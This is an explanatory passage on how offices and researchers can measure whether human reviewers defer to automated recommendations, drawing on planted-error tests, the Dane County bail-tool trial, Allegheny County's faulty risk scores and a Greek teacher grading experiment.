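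But the benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When students had to look for both a T and an O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Students showed little sign of improvement on a letter that the researchers never planted. An office that plants only misread payslips might therefore get better at finding those but no better at finding other errors. Becker and colleagues make a similar point about airports, where real threats vary so much that projected ones may not cover them all.

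Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double screening.

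Feedback can improve or worsen the detection of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every case strengthens the rare-target effect, probably because they are repeatedly told there was nothing to find. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, feedback given only on the planted cases improved detection. It may have made errors seem more common by drawing attention to targets people would otherwise have missed. An office that wants better review should probably tell caseworkers promptly when they miss a planted error, but one that only wants to measure their usual performance should wait until the test is over.

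In all these experiments, people searched images, and checking a benefits claim may be different. Caruso and colleagues also describe tasks in which people sort items one at a time without feedback. In these tasks, the effect can reverse, and people start to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. So we can't assume that Office C's caseworkers miss errors because errors are rare. The office could test this by planting one error per 1,000 claims in some teams and one per 50 in others, chosen at random, and comparing the catch rates.

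Planting errors rarely is the safer way to measure everyday performance, but it is slow. Suppose 50 caseworkers each review 200 claims a month and the office plants one error per 1,000 claims. After two months, it will have planted 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the office's catch rate. An individual caseworker would need more than eight years to receive 20.

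## Comparing decisions made with and without the automated output

To tell how much of the 98.6% agreement comes from the program's influence, the office needs to know what caseworkers would have decided without a recommendation. Planted errors don't show this, so the office has to change what caseworkers see, or when they see it.

In a *decide-first* design, caseworkers record their own answer to a claim before seeing the recommendation, then make a final decision. Comparing the two answers shows which decisions changed. With *random display*, the office hides the recommendation on a randomly chosen share of claims and compares those decisions with the rest. This measures the average effect of seeing the recommendation but doesn't show which decisions it changed. With *altered outputs*, different caseworkers see the same claim with different recommendations, or the same recommendation with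 different labels. If the office assigns the versions at random, any consistent difference in the decisions is due to the alteration.

### Deciding first

Suppose caseworkers record their own answers to 1,000 claims before seeing a program's recommendations, and 950 of those answers match the recommendations. After the caseworkers see the recommendations, 986 of their final decisions match, including the original 950. They therefore switched to the program's answer in 36 of the 50 cases where they had disagreed, or 72%. An ordinary log would show only the final agreement rate of 98.6%.

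The 950 early matches can't be the result of deference, though some may be shared errors.

Whether the caseworkers were wise to switch depends on whether their original answers or their new ones were correct. If a claim has only two possible answers, exactly one is correct in each disagreement, so independent examiners can settle the question by deciding those 50 claims.

| | Program usually right | Caseworkers usually right |
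|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the program was right | 40 | 10 |
| Disagreements in which the caseworker was right | 10 | 40 |
| Switches to the right answer | 33 | 8 |
| Switches to the wrong answer | 3 | 28 |
| Wrong decisions by caseworkers alone | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions by the program alone | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 30 |

All the counts refer to the 50 disagreements. In the first column, seeing the recommendations prevented 30 mistakes by the caseworkers, but the final decisions were no better than the program's own. In the second, the recommendations caused the caseworkers to make 20 extra mistakes, yet their review still removed 10 of the program's errors. Whether the program helps the caseworkers is therefore a separate question from whether they improve on the program, and the two can have opposite answers.

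Researchers use two measures of *appropriate reliance* to separate good switches from bad ones. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switched to the output when their first answer was wrong and the output was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the output was wrong. In the first column, relative AI reliance is 33/40 (82.5%) and relative self-reliance is 7/10 (70%). In the second, they are 8/10 (80%) and 12/40 (30%).

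Both measures need to be high. Someone who yields in 72% of disagreements, chosen at random, would average 72% on the first measure and 28% on the second, for a total of 100%. The total is about 152% for the caseworkers in the first column but only 110% for those in the second, who therefore hardly distinguish good recommendations from bad ones.

Relative self-reliance differs from the catch rate because it leaves out wrong outputs in cases the caseworker also got wrong when working alone. Office B's program produces 100 wrong outputs per 1,000, and its caseworkers override 10 of them. If those 10 were the only cases of the 100 that they decided correctly when working alone, their relative self-reliance is 100% because they kept every correct decision, but their catch rate is 10%.

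A decide-first rule also changes the work it is supposed to measure. Caseworkers who know that a recommendation is coming may enter a hasty first answer, which makes them look more dependent on the program than they normally are. Others may defend their first answer because they have committed to it. The office could discourage hasty answers by withholding the recommendation entirely on some claims, without saying which. Deciding first may not help as a permanent remedy, since physicians who did so in the heart-sound experiment caught fewer of the system's errors.

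### Random display in a Wisconsin court

Showing the program's recommendation on a randomly chosen set of claims and hiding it on the rest measures its effect without asking any caseworker to decide the same claim twice. Suppose final decisions match the recommendation in 98.6% of claims when caseworkers can see it and in 95% when they can't. The net effect is 3.6 percentage points, or 36 decisions per 1,000. The number of changed decisions could be larger, because some caseworkers might decide against a recommendation they would have matched without seeing it. But only 14 in 1,000 decisions disagree with a visible recommendation, so at most 14 moved away from it and at most 50 moved toward it. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed between 36 and 64 decisions per 1,000.

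Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025). At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge there either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple scoring tool, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines those scores with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

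In each case, the judge had a 50% chance of receiving the PSA's recommendation. The arrested person didn't know whether the judge had it, so the recommendation could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision. The researchers could calculate the recommendation in every case, even when the judge never saw it.

The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. When the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 10. The tool therefore influenced some decisions, but most of the agreement would have occurred without it, and the judge still disagreed with the recommendation in about a quarter of cases when it was shown.

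The extra agreement did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate, in the share of people released who went on to commit a new crime, or in the share given cash bail unnecessarily. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

Measuring accuracy required dealing with the selective labels problem, since nobody learns whether a person given cash bail would have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond.

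Random assignment partly solves this problem, because it lets us measure the recommendation's effect on unnecessary bail without knowing how much unnecessary bail there was. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and 560 people in the first group and 540 in the second are released and commit no new crime. We can count these people because they were released. Apart from chance, random assignment also gives both groups the same number of people, N, who would commit no new crime if released. The judge therefore set unnecessary bail for N − 560 people in the first group and N − 540 in the second, a difference of 20 whatever N is.

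This method needs a definition of a correct decision, and the one here is narrow. Bail counts as a mistake if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and release counts as a mistake if the person commits a new crime. The definition leaves out what would have happened under bail, which some people pay to go home.

The court never used the PSA alone to decide cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have done. Even so, they concluded that following it in every case would have led to considerably more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. Full agreement would probably have been worse for the people arrested, even though someone monitoring this court might have seen the judge's rejection of a quarter of the recommendations as a problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues preferred the judge's decisions overall if an unnecessary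 bail order is at least about 1.8 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. At lower ratios, the data didn't clearly favour either.

The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce the chance that what the judge saw in one case would affect another. This problem is bigger in an office that has used its program for years, because caseworkers may have learned what the program usually recommends and apply the same approach when the recommendation is hidden. The experiment would then understate the program's influence.

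### When the output makes no difference

Suppose caseworkers agree with the program on 98.6% of claims whether or not they can see its recommendation. Seeing it can then have changed at most 28 decisions per 1,000, 14 toward the recommendation and 14 away from it. This suggests that caseworkers and the program reach the same answers independently, as they would if both were accurate.

But the caseworkers may have ignored the program. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or very low ones. When a score differed from their decision, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on historical data and lack of context, and they seldom changed the decision. If the benefits office's caseworkers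 treat recommendations this way, they are not deferring to the program, but it also can't help them when it is right and they are wrong.

Caseworkers who are not influenced by the program may still not be reading the claims. If the program recommends payment for 98.6% of claims and a caseworker pays every claim unread, the agreement rate is 98.6% whether the recommendation is visible or hidden. The experiment would correctly show that the program had no influence on this caseworker, but it would not show that the caseworker checked the claims.

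An effect of zero on accuracy is ambiguous too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists performed no better on average when they received an AI's predictions. The paper's explanation is that the predictions were useful, but the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as if they were unrelated to their own information.

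People can rely too little on an AI and also check too little themselves. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people responded too weakly to AI predictions but also reduced their own effort when the AI was confident. Telling people to trust the AI less might make the first problem worse without fixing the second.

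A large effect is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the recommendations influence decisions. Suppose new caseworkers agree with the program on 80% of claims when working alone and on 98.6% when they see its recommendations. The recommendations are clearly changing many of their decisions. If the caseworkers don't yet know the savings rules and the program applies them correctly, most of those changes are improvements. A recommendation can also prompt a more careful review, for example by leading a caseworker to reopen a file and find a payslip they had missed. The office still needs to know the correct decisions on the claims to tell whether the influence is good or bad.

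### Changing the recommendation

Showing reviewers altered outputs is the most direct test for rubber-stamping. Suppose an office shows one claim that it should pay to three groups of 100 randomly chosen caseworkers. The first group sees a recommendation to pay, the second sees a recommendation to refuse, and the third sees no recommendation. In this example, 98 caseworkers in the first group decide to pay, compared with 60 in the second and 90 in the third.

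The correct recommendation led to 8 more correct decisions than no recommendation, and the wrong one led to 30 fewer. The first two groups also show that at least 38% of caseworkers would have followed the program on this claim whether its recommendation was right or wrong. This assumes that the randomly assigned groups are alike, and with 100 people per group, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

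A test that only planted errors would have included just the group given the wrong recommendation. It would have found 40 wrong refusals, but it wouldn't have shown that about 10 of those caseworkers would have refused the claim even without the recommendation, perhaps because they didn't know the rule. Training in the rules might help those 10, but the other 30 need a different remedy.

The same method can separate caseworkers who ignore the program from those who consider it and happen to agree. The office could choose claims that caseworkers often get wrong on their own and show some caseworkers the program's correct recommendations. Seeing the recommendations should improve decisions only for caseworkers who use them.

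In a laboratory experiment, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* compared people helped by a deliberately biased AI with people who had no help. Both groups sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. The assisted group made more errors than the unassisted group on the type of image for which the AI's advice was biased, but almost none on other types. The task was easy, so the wrong advice is the obvious cause of the extra errors.

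### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault once produced something like an altered-output experiment. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Workers on its child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and the tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. The score combined predictions of whether somebody would report the child again and whether the authorities would remove the child from home. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

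For part of the time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts the tool used. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

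The workers responded to the tool by changing which reports they investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But they didn't follow it blindly. They investigated only 66% of the reports that their screens labelled mandatory, and 57% when the label was wrong, even though closing one required approval. So they overrode 43% of wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of correct ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart, though less than the 43% alone might suggest.

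The difference was greater when the tool showed too low a score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the investigated cases, the social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests many of the extra investigations were worthwhile.

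The evidence has weaknesses because the wrong scores were not random. The fault hid some families' records from the tool, so those families differed from others with the same displayed score. The workers could still see the records in the county's database, and they may have investigated because of what they read there, without noticing that the score was wrong. This hardly matters for protecting a child, but it means the overrides might not have alerted anyone to the fault.

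The recalculated score is also only what the tool should have displayed, not the true risk. Some inputs had changed since the original call, for example when somebody identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation could itself have produced new information that raised the later score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered less than the fault.

The paper suggests several reasons why the workers did well: they could hear the caller's account, could look up the underlying records, and had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. Workers hired later wouldn't have that last advantage, so the results may not hold for the same office in a few years.

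The tool has changed as well. The county introduced a second version in December 2018 and described the tool as predicting later placement in foster care (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). In January 2023, the US Justice Department was looking into concerns that the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). The county's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes staff as still using the score alongside their own judgement.

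A later Stanford evaluation, which the county commissioned, compared decisions from October 2019 to March 2021 with those made before the county adopted the tool. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), workers had become more likely to investigate high-risk children and less likely to investigate low-risk ones. This is evidence that the tool continued to influence decisions, but other policies also changed and the pandemic began during those years. The evaluation also didn't test how workers respond to wrong scores.

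### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

An office that suspects its staff accept a recommendation because it comes from a computer can test this by changing only the stated source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a test with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. Half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, worth 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, while the others saw work with one correct answer, worth 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

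When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labeled as coming from the AI rather than a colleague. Their grades were on average about 1.6 points from the fair grade with the AI label and 1.4 with the colleague label. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% (95% range 0.1 to 0.5). When the suggestion was too lenient, they found no significant difference between the labels. The 95% range was from about 0.6 points closer to the fair grade with the AI label to 0.4 points further away, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

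A teacher who accepted the harsh suggestion would have been 3 points off. The average teacher was about half that far off with either label, even with the marked answers on the screen, so the label accounts for a fairly small part of the remaining error. We can't say how much the suggested grade contributed, because every teacher saw one.

The study's explanation for the result is less convincing than the result itself. The study attributes over half of the effect to teachers' belief that the harsh AI was more able, but also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had already done. Younger teachers and those confident with technology seemed to defer more to the harsh AI, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing such groups.

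A benefits office would do well to measure separately how often caseworkers catch wrong refusals and wrong payments suggested by a program. Caseworkers might accept one kind of error more readily than the other, and a combined catch rate would hide this. A label test that found no difference between suggestions attributed to a program and to a colleague wouldn't rule out rubber-stamping, since people can defer to a colleague just as much as to a program.

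A label test can also record each participant's answer before they see the evidence. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose and treat hypothetical urinary infections before and after seeing either an AI prediction or the result of a common dipstick test. Both were equally accurate, so physicians who updated sensibly should have given them equal weight. Recording the first answer lets researchers measure how much each physician's answer changed, which was not possible in the Greek experiment.

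### Cost, ethics and daily work

These comparisons take more staff time than counting overrides. If deciding a claim alone takes 12 minutes and reviewing a recommendation takes 4, a decide-first test on 1,000 claims adds about 133 hours. Examiners then need another 25 hours to settle the 50 disagreements at half an hour each, and more if they also check a sample of the 950 claims where the caseworker's first decision matched the recommendation, to look for shared errors. Even then, the estimate that caseworkers dropped their own decision in 72% of disagreements has a 95% range of about 58% to 83%.

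Random display, which would hide the recommendation on half of the same 1,000 claims, would add only about 67 hours. But it would estimate the 3.6-point effect less precisely, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 5.8 points. The decide-first test would give a range of about 2.4 to 4.8 points because it compares each caseworker with themselves on the same claim.

Hiding a recommendation from a reviewer is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the recommendation helps. In Dane County, the judge decided every case, with or without the tool. If an office has good evidence that its program prevents wrong refusals, hiding the program's recommendations would expose some claimants to avoidable mistakes. The office could reduce that harm by checking the recommendation after the caseworker decides and before the letter goes out.

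Deliberately showing a wrong recommendation in a live case is much harder to defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered a randomised trial of wrong child welfare scores ethically unfeasible, which made the accidental fault especially informative. That objection doesn't apply to every child welfare trial, and the county's summary of the Stanford evaluation mentions a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. An office should use copied claims for deliberate errors, as it would for planted ones.

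Using invented cases avoids the harm but makes the results harder to apply to daily work. The Greek teachers filled in an online survey that took about seven minutes. The correct answers were already marked, and no real student was waiting for a grade. In ordinary grading, they would be more tired and would have to work out the marks themselves, which could make them rely on the AI more. But they would also have a real student to worry about, which might make them check more carefully.

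Randomly showing or hiding the recommendation in live work avoids most of this artificiality, but caseworkers can see when it is missing and may take unusual care with those claims if the experiment lasts only a week. Hiding the recommendation on 2% of claims throughout the year would make such claims a normal part of the job, though a small office would need a long time to get a precise answer.

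A permanent arrangement would also detect gradual change. Suppose that over three years, agreement falls from 95% to 85% on claims where the program's output is hidden, but stays at 98.6% where it is visible. Either the caseworkers are losing the skill to decide alone or the program is getting worse and they are following it anyway. Examiners could find out which by deciding a sample of the claims with hidden output themselves.
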